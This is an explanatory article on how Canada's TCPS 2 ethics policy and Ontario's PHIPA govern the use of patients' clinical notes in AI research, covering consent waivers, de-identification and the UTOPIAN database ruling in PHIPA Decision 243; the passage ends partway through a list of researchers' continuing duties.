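# Using patients' clinical notes in AI research in Canada: ethics review and privacy law

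## Which rules apply when AI research uses clinical notes?

Clinical notes are the free text that health workers write about their patients, such as progress notes, referral letters and discharge summaries. Researchers in Canada use this text to build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually without asking each patient. A national ethics policy and health-privacy law both apply to this research. Universities and hospitals accept the ethics policy as a condition of federal research funding, and research ethics boards (REBs) apply it to each study. Health-privacy law is mostly provincial and binds the hospitals and clinics that hold the notes, as well as the people who receive notes from them. An AI project usually has to satisfy both the policy and the law, and permission under one does not count as permission under the other.

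### What notes contain, and what researchers do with them

A single clinical note can hold many details about a patient. *PHIPA Decision 243* (2024), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's ruling on a University of Toronto research database named UTOPIAN, includes an example from the university. A specialist faxes a consultation letter to a family doctor, whose office files it as a PDF. The letter could give the patient's name and contact details alongside the symptoms, tests, diagnosis and follow-up advice. Other notes also mention a patient's job, a divorce or a sister's illness.

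Structured data, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescription lists, are much easier to share than notes because they sit in fixed fields, so whoever prepares the file can delete the column that holds the name. In a note, the name or other details that identify the patient can appear anywhere. UTOPIAN began with structured data on demographics, conditions, medications and visits, without direct identifiers, and grew to cover about 600,000 patients at nearly 600 primary care practices. In 2020 the university asked its REB for permission to collect the free text as well. It argued that some studies need the full clinical picture and that unstructured text lends itself to AI and text-mining methods. In the same request, it conceded that some of the files, stored as images, "cannot be de-identified".

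Clinical notes are useful to AI researchers because they can contain details that codes leave out. A code records that a patient has heart failure, while the note may record what made the doctor suspect it, what the doctor ruled out and how sure the doctor was. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can process such passages directly. Researchers also need real discharge letters to test whether a model summarises them accurately.

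Researchers put notes to three different uses:

- **Training** sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, by exposing it to large amounts of text.
- **Adjusting**, which the field usually calls fine-tuning, continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of notes, so that it picks up a hospital's abbreviations or a particular task.
- **Testing** leaves the parameters alone. The model reads notes and produces, say, a list of diagnoses, and researchers compare the list with what clinicians concluded.

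These uses carry different privacy risks because only training and adjusting change the model itself. But all three involve someone handling patients' notes, which is enough for the ethics policy and the privacy statutes to apply.

### The ethics policy

The policy is the Tri-Council Policy Statement, whose current edition is the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)* (2022). It belongs jointly to Canada's three federal research agencies, which fund health research, natural sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. TCPS 2 gets its force from a contract rather than a statute. Every institution must accept that contract, the Government of Canada's *Agreement on the Administration of Agency Grants and Awards by Research Institutions*, before an agency will fund it directly. The current agreement runs from April 2023 to March 2028.

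An institution that signs the agreement undertakes to follow TCPS 2 in all research involving humans "carried out under its auspices". This duty to the agencies applies even when a company or charity pays for a university's study. The institution must also make sure that an REB approves the work before it starts and that the approval stays in force for as long as the work continues. An agency that finds a serious breach can suspend or end funding, demand money back and, in exceptional cases, declare the institution ineligible to apply. The agreement provides no remedy for a patient whose notes a researcher has mishandled. A company or private clinic outside the agreement has no duty to follow TCPS 2, although it may choose to.

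The Panel on Research Ethics counts everyone whose data are relevant to answering the research question as a participant, so a patient whose discharge summary goes into a test set is a participant even if they have never heard of the study. Reusing clinical notes in research is **secondary use**, which TCPS 2 defines as the use in research of information originally collected for another purpose, with health care records as one example. The policy requires consent for secondary use of identifiable information unless the researcher satisfies the REB that a set of conditions is met.

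### The privacy statutes

Health-privacy law is largely provincial because the Constitution Act, 1867 gives the provinces authority over hospitals and over "property and civil rights", which covers most private dealings. *Privacy Legislation by Province or Territory*, a table from HDRN Canada, a national network for health-data research, lists a separate health-information statute for most provinces and territories. The statutes have similar definitions, though Manitoba and Saskatchewan use the term "trustee" where Ontario uses "custodian". Ontario's statute is the *Personal Health Information Protection Act, 2004* (PHIPA), and its definitions are a good guide to the rest.

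A **custodian** is a person or organisation on a statutory list that has custody or control of personal health information because of its work. The list includes health care practitioners, group practices, hospitals, long-term care homes, pharmacies and laboratories. A doctor who works on a hospital's behalf is ordinarily its "agent", which means the doctor acts for the hospital's purposes and not their own, so the person who wrote a note may have no authority to give it to a research team.

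**Personal health information** is identifying information about an individual, oral or recorded, that relates to matters such as the person's physical or mental health, family health history or care. Information is identifying if it names the person or if someone could foreseeably use it, alone or with other information, to work out who the person is. When a record contains personal health information, PHIPA treats any other identifying information in that record as personal health information too. This matters for free text because a line in a progress note about the neighbour who drove the patient to hospital gets the same protection as the diagnosis.

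A "researcher" is a person or organisation that conducts research, such as a university or a company. "Research" is a systematic investigation designed to develop or establish principles, facts or generalizable knowledge. To "use" information is to view it, handle it or otherwise deal with it, which includes both training a new model on clinical notes and running a finished model over them.

PHIPA applies to custodians and to anyone who receives personal health information from them, so it still applies after a researcher copies the notes to a university server. Ontario's privacy commissioner, an independent official, enforces the law and can review complaints, start a review without a complaint, make orders and impose administrative penalties.

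### Why one permission does not supply the other

Suppose a university team wants ten thousand discharge summaries from an Ontario hospital. The university has agreed with the federal agencies that a research ethics board (REB) must approve the study. The hospital must obey Ontario's health privacy law, PHIPA, which allows it to release identifiable notes for research only if certain conditions are met. The two institutions have separate duties and answer to different authorities.

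People get confused because the REB has a role under both the ethics rules and privacy law. Before a custodian can disclose notes to a researcher without patients' consent, PHIPA requires an REB's approval, a written research plan and an agreement between the researcher and the custodian. A hospital that studies its own notes also needs a plan and an REB's approval. One board can often review a study for both purposes if it meets the membership rules in an Ontario regulation. Even with the board's approval, the custodian can refuse to disclose the notes unless another law requires it.

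By its own terms, TCPS 2 does not replace the law. Its opening chapter makes researchers responsible for finding out which privacy laws apply to them and complying with those laws. The Panel on Research Ethics lists obtaining "any other necessary permission" among the conditions for secondary use without consent. Where law and ethical principle conflict, the Panel advises researchers to try to comply with the law while applying the principles, and to consult colleagues, the REB or a lawyer.

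The UTOPIAN ruling shows that ethics review does not by itself satisfy privacy law. The University of Toronto had gone to its REB in 2013 and returned over the years for renewals and amendments, but the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario still found that it had breached PHIPA. The university had not given the contributing practices copies of the research plan and the board's decision, and it had tried to change its agreements with them merely by sending notice. It had also kept collecting data during two periods when the board's approval had lapsed. The commissioner held that the university had no authority under the statute for this collection, even though the practices had agreed to contribute.

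TCPS 2 and PHIPA also differ in scope. If researchers can show that a set of notes no longer identifies anyone, PHIPA's rules on releasing personal health information do not apply, but TCPS 2 still requires an REB to review the secondary use of the notes. Conversely, a study confined to patients who have died could conceivably fall outside TCPS 2's wording while remaining fully subject to PHIPA. TCPS 2 lists research involving "living human participants" among the work that needs review, whereas PHIPA protects a person's information until 50 years after death or 120 years after the record was created, whichever comes first.

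A hospital that checks a summarising tool against its own notes, purely to improve its own service, may be doing quality improvement rather than research, and TCPS 2 places quality improvement outside REB review. PHIPA separately allows a custodian to use personal health information to improve the quality of its care without a research plan. The same exercise, such as running a model on five hundred notes and counting the errors, could be either research or quality improvement. The distinction depends on whether the hospital means to extend knowledge or only to manage its own service, not on the method or an intention to publish. The Panel on Research Ethics directs researchers in doubt to ask the REB, which makes the final decision on exemption. If the hospital later wants to use the same results to answer a research question, that becomes secondary use and may need REB review.

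### Where federal law fits

Baker McKenzie's *Canada private sector privacy reform returns* (2026) describes the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) as governing personal information in the course of commercial activities, and reports on Bill C-36, which would replace it. PIPEDA therefore applies to clinical notes mainly when a business handles them. The federal cabinet can exempt organisations from PIPEDA in a province whose own statute is substantially similar, and in 2005 it exempted Ontario's custodians for their handling of health information within the province.

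Federal legislation on the exchange of health records may also apply only in certain provinces. The Connected Care for Canadians Act, reintroduced as Bill S-5, would require health-technology suppliers to let their systems share data. Mondaq's *Federal Government Re-Introduces the Connected Care for Canadians Act as Bill S-5* compares the Act's reach to that of PIPEDA, a federal law with the same limit. For a researcher seeking notes from a hospital, the provincial statute is usually still the first law to read, along with TCPS 2.

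The table sets out who decides what when a researcher in Ontario asks for notes that identify patients.

| Who | What they decide | Where their say ends |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to consent, if someone asks; what preferences to express about research use | An REB may let a study proceed without consent, though researchers must respect preferences they know about |
| Custodian | Whether to release the notes, and on what conditions | Cannot release them for research without consent unless an REB has approved the research plan |
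| REB | Whether the study is ethically acceptable, and whether it may proceed without consent | Cannot compel a custodian to release notes |
| Privacy commissioner | Whether a custodian or researcher has broken the privacy statute, and what must follow | Does not approve each study in advance under PHIPA's research procedure |

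## When may an ethics board allow notes to be used without consent?

An REB can waive the need for patients' consent only for projects it reviews, and some work on clinical notes does not need review under TCPS 2.

### Which projects need review

Ethics review applies to research, which the Panel on Research Ethics defines as work intended to extend knowledge through a systematic or disciplined inquiry. The methods and conclusions of such an inquiry should withstand the scrutiny of other researchers in the field. Pilot studies count as research, so a team that wants to try its model on fifty notes to see whether a full study is feasible needs approval before it starts.

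Two exemptions might seem to cover clinical notes. Article 2.5 exempts quality assurance, quality improvement and program evaluation from REB review if the organisation uses them "exclusively for assessment, management or improvement purposes". Hospitals do this work routinely, usually without the consent of the people it affects.

Article 2.4 exempts research from REB review if it relies only on the secondary use of anonymous information. The Panel on Research Ethics uses "anonymous" only for information that never had identifiers attached, such as an unsigned survey. No clinical note qualifies, even if someone later removes every identifier, because clinicians write notes about patients they can name. The Panel's *Scope*, a set of answers to questions about the policy, applies the same reasoning to research data repositories, so a Canadian team that downloads a de-identified set of notes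 from one will generally need REB review.

### One method, two projects

The Ontario hospital in the earlier example runs a summarising tool on 500 of its own notes and counts the errors. If it only wants to decide whether to keep the tool, the check falls under Article 2.5, and PHIPA requires neither the patients' consent nor a research plan. The Panel also treats product testing as quality improvement when the sole purpose is to assess or improve the product.

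Suppose the staff design the check for publication. They use the same 500 notes and counts, but they want to find out whether tools of this kind drop medication changes from long notes, and want other hospitals to rely on the answer. This is research, so the staff need an REB's approval and, under PHIPA, a research plan.

Publishing alone would not have made it research. According to the Panel, a study becomes research when it addresses a question whose answer may extend knowledge to other programs. This test is hard to apply because people usually publish results so that others can learn from them. The University of British Columbia's *Checklist for Research Requiring Ethics Review* acknowledges "a high degree of uncertainty" about where the line falls. The University of Alberta's *Differences Between Research, Quality Assurance + Quality Improvement* places research and quality assurance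 or improvement on a continuum. If a team knows at the outset that its work has both purposes, the Alberta office requires review before the work starts.

Island Health, a health authority in British Columbia, has a stricter rule for AI. Its guide, *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), lets staff call a project quality improvement only when they already know the benefits and risks of what they are introducing, and says that for most AI in health care they do not. TCPS 2 has no such test, since Article 2.5 depends on the project's purpose. Island Health's reasoning is persuasive for a tool about to influence treatment, because a system that proved safe in one hospital may fail in another. It is less persuasive for the 500-note check, which changes nobody's care. But the REB makes the final decision on exemptions, so a local board can hold its own staff to the stricter view. The Panel on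 Research Ethics has not settled the matter. Its list of latest guidance, with items up to May 2026, includes nothing on AI.

Hospitals handle the uncertainty by having someone outside the project team decide. Baycrest, an Ontario hospital, requires teams to describe the program, its target population and the problem it addresses in its *Program Evaluation / Quality Improvement Application Form* (2026), and the REB uses the answers to decide whether the project is exempt. At another Ontario hospital, SAH's *Differentiating Quality Improvement, Quality Assurance and Program Evaluation from Research* (2021) reserves the exemption for internal projects with operational or administrative purposes. Some provinces have tools for projects that REBs do not review, such as Alberta Innovates' *ARECCI Ethics Screening Tool* (2025), which is for quality and evaluation projects that involve people or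 their health information and may still put them at risk.

Asking early also keeps publication possible. Island Health warns that journals often want an approval certificate or an exemption letter, and its REB does not approve projects retroactively. A hospital that might publish its 500-note check should get the exemption in writing before anyone opens the notes.

### Five categories of identifiability

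Once a project counts as research, the REB has to decide how easily someone could identify the patients. TCPS 2 has five categories.

| Category | Meaning in TCPS 2 | A discharge summary in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Directly identifying | Includes a direct identifier, such as a name or personal health number | The summary as the hospital filed it |
| Indirectly identifying | A combination of details, such as birth date, home and an unusual characteristic, could reasonably identify the person | No name or number, but the text describes a lighthouse keeper with a very rare cancer |
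| Coded | A code replaces the direct identifiers, and someone may hold the key that links codes to names | "Patient 0417", with the key in the hospital's records office |
| Anonymized | The direct identifiers are gone for good, no key exists, and the risk of identification from the remaining details is low or very low | Names and telling details removed, and no key kept |
| Anonymous | The information never had identifiers, and the risk of identification is low or very low | None, because the hospital knew whom it was treating |

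The categories help in deciding whether the information is identifiable or non-identifiable in the project at hand. Information is non-identifiable if it does not identify anyone "for all practical purposes", alone or combined with other available information. The Panel on Research Ethics prefers that researchers use anonymous or anonymized data. The next best option is de-identified data whose key stays with the custodian or an independent third party. As a last resort, researchers may collect identifiable data and de-identify them as soon as they can.

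Ethics boards and lawyers can mean different things by "de-identified." Henderson (2025), in *Health Care AI and the Governance of De-identified and Anonymized Data*, explains that the word generally describes information that no longer identifies a person directly but could still do so indirectly. PHIPA's definition of "de-identify" is stricter and comes close to what privacy specialists call anonymized. Information that meets this definition is largely outside the Act, according to *De-identification, anonymization, aggregation*, an article by the law firm Lerners. A researcher who tells both a hospital lawyer and an REB that some notes are "de-identified" may therefore be making two different claims. The TCPS 2 terms "anonymous" and "anonymized" also cause trouble. In November 2024 the federal Secretariat on Responsible Conduct of Research held a session on possible problems with them,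 *Reflecting on the TCPS definitions of "anonymous" and "anonymized"*.

### Why de-identified notes still go to the board

Article 5.5B covers research that relies exclusively on the secondary use of non-identifiable information. Researchers must seek REB review but do not have to seek consent. They must satisfy the board that the information is non-identifiable in their project.

The policy illustrates this with coded data. If the researcher has access to the key that links codes to names, the data may identify people and the researcher needs consent. Without that access, the board may judge the data non-identifiable, in which case the researcher does not need consent. For example, suppose a hospital replaces the name on each discharge summary with a number. A hospital doctor on the research team who can open the key is working with identifiable information, but a university colleague who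 receives only the numbered summaries may not be.

Free text can identify patients even without the key that links notes to them, since a summary with no name on it can still describe someone a reader would recognise. That is a good reason to keep ethics review even when consent is not required. Otherwise, only the people who want the notes would judge whether they identify anybody.

*AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)* (2025), a study from the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario in Ottawa, used de-identified data that only the hospital's research institute analysed. The REB approved the work in February 2022. The paper reports both that the study did not require consent and that the board waived the requirement. These are different routes, because under Article 5.5B there is no consent requirement to waive. The same board approved *Magnitude and Impact of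 Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025), for which the custodians de-identified their datasets before the researchers received them. The researchers worked on a secure server with restricted access. Those datasets were tables, which are easier to de-identify than notes.

Article 5.5B relies on the concept of non-identifiable information. In *Privacy Concerns with Commercial Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, Murdoch, Jandura and Caulfield (2021) call this concept "increasingly questionable or even dubious" because methods of re-identifying people keep improving. If they are right, more requests for notes will have to meet the stricter conditions for identifiable information.

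### The six conditions for identifiable notes

A university team might ask an Ontario hospital for 50,000 discharge summaries, written over ten years, to train a model that lists each patient's medication changes. Software can remove most names but may miss some, so the team would treat the summaries as identifiable. Under Article 5.5A, the REB may approve the study without consent only if the team satisfies it on six points.

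1. Identifiable information is essential to the research. Convenience is not enough. The team has to explain why it cannot use summaries that the hospital has already made non-identifiable, and a careful board will also ask why it needs 50,000 of them. Henderson describes a maxim among AI developers, "the more data, the better", which arises because they often cannot tell in advance which details will help a model. The maxim may be sound engineering, but it does not show that every summary is essential.

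2. The use is unlikely to harm the patients. Discharge summaries can record an overdose, an HIV diagnosis or violence at home, and a leak could do real damage. Where the information is especially sensitive, the board may require the team to discuss the project with people who can help identify its ethical implications, and may then require changes. The Panel makes clear that these discussions do not stand in for the patients' consent.

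3. The researchers will take appropriate measures to protect privacy and safeguard the information. Article 5.3, discussed below, sets out what the board should look at.

4. The researchers will comply with any preferences that patients are known to have expressed. If a patient has told the hospital not to use their record for research, the hospital must take that patient's summaries out before it releases the rest. The condition covers known preferences only, so it does nothing for a patient whom nobody ever asked.

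5. It is impossible or impracticable to seek consent. For a request of this size, most of the argument is about this condition.

6. The researchers have obtained any other necessary permission. In Ontario that includes the hospital's agreement to release the summaries. Elsewhere, privacy law may require the custodian to get approval from a privacy commissioner or another body first.

A team that doesn't meet all six conditions must ask the patients for consent. Even if it meets them, the board can still refuse, because Article 5.5A provides only that the board "may" approve the research. If the summaries can be identified as coming from a First Nations, Inuit or Métis community, Articles 9.20 to 9.22 also apply.

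An Ontario board must also consider the factors in PHIPA. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Use and Disclosure of Personal Health Information for Broader Public Health Purposes* (2021) lists them: whether the research could reach its goals without personal health information, whether the safeguards are adequate, whether getting consent would be impractical, and the public interest both in the research and in protecting privacy. Most of these overlap with the six conditions in Article 5.5A, which do not include the public interest. Under PHIPA the board weighs these factors, whereas Article 5.5A requires every condition to be met.

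### Safeguards, linkage and follow-up

Article 5.3 requires researchers to tell the REB how they will protect information from collection through use and publication to storage or disposal. The board considers the type of information, any limits on its use, how a security failure would affect patients, and whether the researchers expect to combine it with other data. The team would have to describe where it will store the 50,000 summaries, who can open them, whether it will encrypt them, and what will happen to every copy.

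AI projects raise points that Article 5.3 does not mention. Island Health expects a data management plan that states the sources of the training data, the features the team will use at each stage of the model's development, and how the team will delete or anonymize the data at the end. TCPS 2 is less strict on the last point and cautions boards against automatically requiring researchers to destroy their data, because others may have good uses for them later.

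Island Health also forbids researchers to process identifiable research data with generative tools such as ChatGPT unless participants consent, and recommends de-identifying data and using secure, encrypted platforms. The guide is written mainly with consent forms in mind and does not explain how this rule fits with Article 5.5A. A team that wanted to run identifiable notes through such a tool without consent would first have to settle with the board how the two fit together.

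Article 5.7 deals with data linkage, which means joining records about the same people from different sources. For example, the team might want to match the discharge summaries with pharmacy records to check whether the model has listed the right drugs. The team must get the REB's approval before it links anything, and its application must describe both sets of data and how likely the link is to create identifiable information. If that is likely, the team must also show that the link is essential to the research and that it will secure the result. Details that are harmless on their own can single out one person when combined, such as an admission date in one file and a rare prescription in another. The Panel on Research Ethics therefore advises that only a few people should merge the data. It may be better still for the organisation that holds the data, in this case the hospital, to do the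 linking and remove the identifiers before it releases anything.

Researchers sometimes find something that matters to a patient. For example, a model might flag a summary that recommends a biopsy, and the researchers might find no sign that it was done. Article 5.6 requires them to get the REB's approval for a plan before they contact the patient, and the Panel prefers that the original custodian make the contact. In Ontario, researchers may not contact patients unless the custodian has first obtained the patients' consent to being contacted, as the Information and Privacy Commissioner explains.

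### What counts as impracticable

The Panel defines impracticable as "undue hardship or onerousness that jeopardizes the conduct of the research", which excludes mere inconvenience. Consent may be impracticable when the group is very large, or when its members have probably died, live far apart or are hard to trace. The money and staff time needed to find and ask everyone also count if they would impose undue hardship, as does the privacy risk of tracking people down. In some places, privacy law bars researchers from using the records to contact patients at all.

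Finding a patient's current address, sending a letter and recording the answer might take ten minutes. If each of the 50,000 discharge summaries belongs to a different patient, asking for consent would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person. A project with a modest grant could not do that much work. If the team only wanted to test a finished model on 500 summaries, asking would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks, which would be inconvenient but probably would not jeopardize the research.

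Hospital boards have turned the definition into more specific questions. The IWK Research Ethics Board's *Waiver of Consent* (2023), from Nova Scotia, tells reviewers to look for "concrete and substantial obstacles rather than mere inconvenience". Reviewers consider whether the cost of reaching everyone would force the researchers to abandon the study, whether contact details are permanently lost, whether asking would distress patients, and whether a study limited to people who are easy to contact would be too biased to be valid. The guide draws on the province's toolkit for custodians, which says researchers should consider or attempt every available means of asking for consent.

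Research ethics boards (REBs) have long had to judge for themselves when obtaining consent is impracticable. In 2006, *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry*, a paper on Canada's stroke registry, reported that no province's legislation gave clear guidance on the question. The law in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario expressly left the judgement to REBs. International practice gives boards a minimum standard but little further guidance. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (2025), which compares guidelines from several countries including Canada, found broad agreement that inconvenience does not justify a waiver and that consent remains the norm wherever researchers can practicably obtain it, even if a study meets every other criterion.

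### Does a large dataset meet the condition too easily?

The main criticism is that the condition restrains projects less as they include more patients, because a larger group makes it easier to argue that seeking consent is impracticable. The Panel lists very large groups first among its examples of when consent may be impracticable, and AI developers want very large groups.

In *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022) reviewed 42 articles and found that many treated a large number of participants as a reason not to seek consent. None specified how many would be too many. In research on electronic health records, the review reports, ethics committees tended to consider the number of participants alone, while researchers weighed it against their project's resources. Under the researchers' approach, a team with a smaller budget can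 more easily show that consent is impracticable. Laurijssen and colleagues warn that if committees are too permissive, researchers may design their studies so that consent is infeasible, for instance by cutting costs and logistics.

Kosseim and Brady, writing in the *McGill Journal of Law and Health*, argue that technological design and feasibility should not be enough to justify moving away from consent, because those obstacles result from choices people made earlier for practical reasons. For example, if a hospital buys a record system with no way to ask patients about research, it will find consent impracticable for every study that follows. Murdoch, Jandura and Caulfield (2022) argue in *Privacy Considerations in the Canadian Regulation of Commercially-Operated Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* that when a company receives patient data from a public health system, it can be feasible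 to contact patients again about new uses if the two integrate their work properly.

Defenders of the exception reply that some obstacles would remain whatever system a hospital built. If the summaries go back ten years, some patients will have died and others will have moved. Patients who answer may also differ from those who don't. Laurijssen and colleagues cite a cohort study in which elderly women and severely ill patients tended not to respond to a request to use their data. A model trained only on the summaries of people who replied would have the least data on the patients who often have the longest medication lists.

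That is a serious problem, but there is disagreement about whether it makes consent impracticable. Laurijssen and colleagues think it does not, because researchers can still ask for consent. They think a board should instead consider whether a biased study would be valuable enough to do. The IWK Research Ethics Board, however, counts severe bias as a factor in judging impracticability. The Panel's definition fits the IWK approach at least as well as it fits Laurijssen and colleagues' view, because bias that prevents a study from producing a valid answer arguably jeopardizes the conduct of the research.

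Seeking consent can itself create a privacy risk. In *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay* (2025), an American study that did not use AI, the researchers had only de-identified data on 2,274 patients and 11,448 members of their care teams. They and their ethics committee concluded that seeking consent would increase the study's main risk, because the researchers would have had to learn everyone's identity to ask. This argument is strong for de-identified notes but much weaker when a team is requesting identifiable summaries anyway. The hospital could also often avoid the problem by sending the consent letters itself.

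The strongest answer to the criticism is that size can satisfy only one of the six conditions. A team requesting 50,000 summaries still has to show that it needs identifiable text, that patients are unlikely to be harmed and that its safeguards are adequate. But this answer holds only if boards ask what the study could not show with fewer summaries. If they accept 50,000 without asking, the size of the request will have settled the consent issue before they consider it.

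Boards can also ask researchers for something less than consent, such as notifying patients and letting them withdraw. Laurijssen and colleagues point out that researchers who use health records, unlike those who work in emergencies, have time to provide for patients' autonomy even when they cannot ask everyone for consent. An article by Chen and colleagues, included in their review, explores notice with a right to withdraw for the secondary use of data and samples. Article 5.5A does not require such a notice, but in Ontario PHIPA allows an REB to attach conditions to its approval, so a board there could require one.

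## What must researchers do before an Ontario hospital or clinic releases notes?

To get identifiable notes from an Ontario hospital or clinic without patients' consent, a researcher must follow section 44 of PHIPA. The researcher sends the hospital or clinic a written application, a research plan and an REB's decision approving the plan, and then signs an agreement about how they will handle the notes.

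UTOPIAN, the University of Toronto database described earlier, shows how each step can go wrong. In PHIPA Decision 243, Jennifer Olijnyk, an investigator in the privacy commissioner's office, compared what the university had done with section 44, clause by clause. Drummond and El Emam (2024), in *Privacy, Policy, and Health Data*, a presentation from the commissioner's office, called the decision a major finding about the conduct of research studies.

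### How UTOPIAN came to hold whole charts

UTOPIAN began in 2013 as the Toronto part of a national network that gathers data from family doctors' electronic records. About every three months, university staff or a software vendor copied data from each practice. At first, the research plan limited collection to structured data without direct identifiers.

The university's 2020 request for free text covered nearly everything in a patient's chart, including scanned documents, partly to make the data "more amenable to artificial intelligence/text-mining methodology". UTOPIAN would also start collecting names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and health card numbers to improve its methods for removing identifiers from the notes. A program that has a patient's name can search the text for it. But the university would then hold details that the original plan had excluded.

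In July 2022 a group of doctors complained anonymously to the commissioner, arguing that UTOPIAN needed patients' consent. One of them told Global News that they had not received an adequate explanation of UTOPIAN's process before signing over patient data, according to The Varsity's *Group of GTA doctors launches privacy complaint against U of T* (2023). Bernard Dickens, a professor emeritus of health law at the university, told the newspaper that family doctors' duty of confidentiality to their patients differs from the privacy law governing health research. A doctor can therefore feel that releasing notes betrays a patient's trust even when PHIPA permits it.

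The commissioner's office could not contact the complainants, so it opened a file on its own initiative. Olijnyk assumed that running UTOPIAN counted as research in order to assess the university's compliance, and returned to that assumption at the end.

### The application and the research plan

PHIPA does not specify what the written application must contain, but it requires the research plan to give each researcher's affiliation, the aims of the study and the public or scientific benefit the researchers expect. An Ontario regulation under the Act, *O. Reg. 329/04* (2004), adds twelve more items to the plan. The table groups all the required items, with entries that the university team from the earlier example might write to request 50,000 discharge summaries.

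| What the plan must set out | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| The study, its aims, expected benefit and duration | Train and test a model that lists medication changes; three years |
| The information needed and where it will come from | Ten years of summaries from the hospital's record system |
| How the team will use the information, and any linkage to other records | Train on 45,000 summaries and test on 5,000; match the test set with pharmacy records |
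| Why the study needs personal health information and any linkage | Name-removal software misses some names; pharmacy records show whether the model's lists are right |
| Why the team is not seeking consent | Many patients have died or moved, and the team cannot afford to trace the rest |
| Foreseeable harms and benefits, and the response to the harms | A leak could expose an HIV diagnosis; nobody may copy summaries off the server |
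| Everyone with access, with their affiliations, roles and qualifications | Two data scientists and a pharmacist who marks the medication changes |
| Safeguards, how long the information stays identifiable, and its return or disposal | Encrypted storage; deletion of all summaries after three years |
| Funding, applications to other REBs and conflicts of interest | A federal grant; no other application; one member advises a software company |

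The University of Toronto gave the practices a letter and a consent form, which went through eight versions over the life of the project, but never gave them its research plan. The university's *Letter of Information and Physician Consent* (2021) described what UTOPIAN would extract, where it would store the data and how patients could opt out. The university argued that it had written the letter to be readable, that the letter set out the approved plan, and that practices could request copies of the REB's approvals. No practice had ever done so.

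Olijnyk was not persuaded, because the university had never told the practices that they could ask. It also had not made clear that its authority to collect records depended on an REB approval that could expire, and its letter described the database as "intended to be ongoing". Olijnyk commended the attempt at plain language but noted that the university could easily have sent the plan and the REB's decision with the letter. A busy family doctor might never have opened them, but a custodian can refuse a release, and to use that power well it needs to know what the REB approved and for how long.

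### The ethics board's decision

An REB that approves a plan under PHIPA must have at least five members, including one with no affiliation to whoever set up the board, one who knows research ethics, one who knows privacy issues, and two with expertise in the methods or the subject of the research. The board cannot act if a participating member's personal interest in the study or in the release of the information creates a real or apparent conflict. The regulation does not require a member who understands AI, so two hospital physicians could meet the expertise requirement for a study of discharge summaries.

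Any board that meets these requirements can review the study, even if it doesn't belong to the hospital that holds the notes. Since March 2020, the Act has stated explicitly that one board's decision is enough. Drummond and El Emam add that review by several boards is a choice made by the organizations involved, not a legal requirement. A hospital can still insist on a review by its own board, because it is free to refuse to release the notes.

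Under subsection 44(3), the board must consider whether the research needs personal health information, whether the safeguards are adequate, the public interest in both the research and patients' privacy, and whether getting consent would be impractical. The research plan provides information on each of these, and the board can consider anything else it finds relevant. The board must give its decision in writing, with reasons and any conditions, and the researcher gives a copy to the custodian.

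UTOPIAN's ethics approval lapsed twice while the university went on collecting records. From August 7 to October 4, 2018, scheduled extractions took information from 33 custodians. The university blamed its ethics application system, which had not sent the usual reminders. The university did not mention the extractions when it applied for renewal or tell the custodians about them, and at that time it left the information in the database.

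The approval expired again on November 13, 2022. On January 5, 2023, a vendor carried out an extraction that nobody had cancelled, taking records from four groups with 29 family physicians. This time the university shut down the server, told the REB and the affected practices, and destroyed the records. An audit showed that nobody had used them.

Both collections broke section 44. Olijnyk reasoned that the duty to give custodians an REB's approval implies that the approval must still be valid on the day of the release. If an AI project draws notes automatically from a live record system, the software will keep copying them after the legal authority to do so has ended, unless someone ties the extraction schedule to the approval's expiry date.

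Olijnyk also asked whether the university had told the federal health research agency about the 2023 lapse, given its obligations under TCPS 2. The university had not done so. The agency did not fund UTOPIAN itself, but it funded the university and several projects that used UTOPIAN's data.

### The agreement with the custodian

In the agreement, the researcher must promise to comply with any conditions the hospital or clinic sets on the use, security, disclosure, return or disposal of the information. A hospital could require, for instance, that its discharge summaries stay on its own server. PHIPA limits the fee a hospital or clinic can charge for releasing information to reasonable cost recovery, unless a regulation sets another amount.

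The university's letter and consent form were not labelled a research agreement, but Olijnyk accepted that they amounted to one once signed. Doctors who signed would broadly have known that they were releasing patients' information for research. Eight practices also signed separate data transfer agreements, and some asked for restrictions, such as keeping health card numbers from ICES, a research institute that received UTOPIAN data.

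The trouble came when UTOPIAN expanded to whole charts. On June 12, 2020, its director emailed the practices that it would add free text and patient identifiers, and that any practice that did not wish to take part should say so. A second email followed two weeks later. The university put read receipts on both emails and followed up when one bounced. It did not ask anyone to sign the new version of the agreement, and it treated silence as acceptance.

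The university defended this approach by pointing out that PHIPA does not say how the parties must amend a research agreement. It argued that effective communication was enough, and that requiring an express reply from each of the nearly 600 practices would impede research.

Olijnyk answered that an agreement needs two parties, so the custodian has to communicate its acceptance. An email can land in a spam folder, and a read receipt shows only that someone opened the message. The university could have included a link for doctors to click if they accepted. Olijnyk gave the most weight to the size of the change, since the university had gone from selected fields to nearly everything in the chart. Olijnyk also found the reliance on opting out particularly concerning because one purpose was to make the data suitable for AI.

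As a result, the version that each practice had signed still governed its records. Versions from before 2020 limited collection mostly to data on chronic conditions and did not allow UTOPIAN to retain direct identifiers. When the university took whole charts from practices that had signed those versions, it broke its agreements with them and therefore PHIPA.

Olijnyk held only that silence did not count as acceptance "in these circumstances" and did not decide whether a researcher could make a minor administrative change by notice alone. In its *PHIPA Decision 243 Case of Note* (2024), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario likewise advises researchers to get clear and explicit acceptance of "significant" amendments. Moving from coded fields to free text is plainly significant, so a hospital that released laboratory results for a prediction model has not agreed to release its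 discharge summaries for a language model.

### Duties once the notes arrive

Subsection 44(6) sets the researcher's continuing duties. They must:

- follow the REB's conditions and the agreement with the custodian;
- use the information only for the purposes in the approved plan;
- not publish it in a form that could reasonably let someone identify a patient;
- not pass it on, unless the law requires it or the regulation allows it;
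- not contact patients unless the custodian has first obtained their consent to being contacted;
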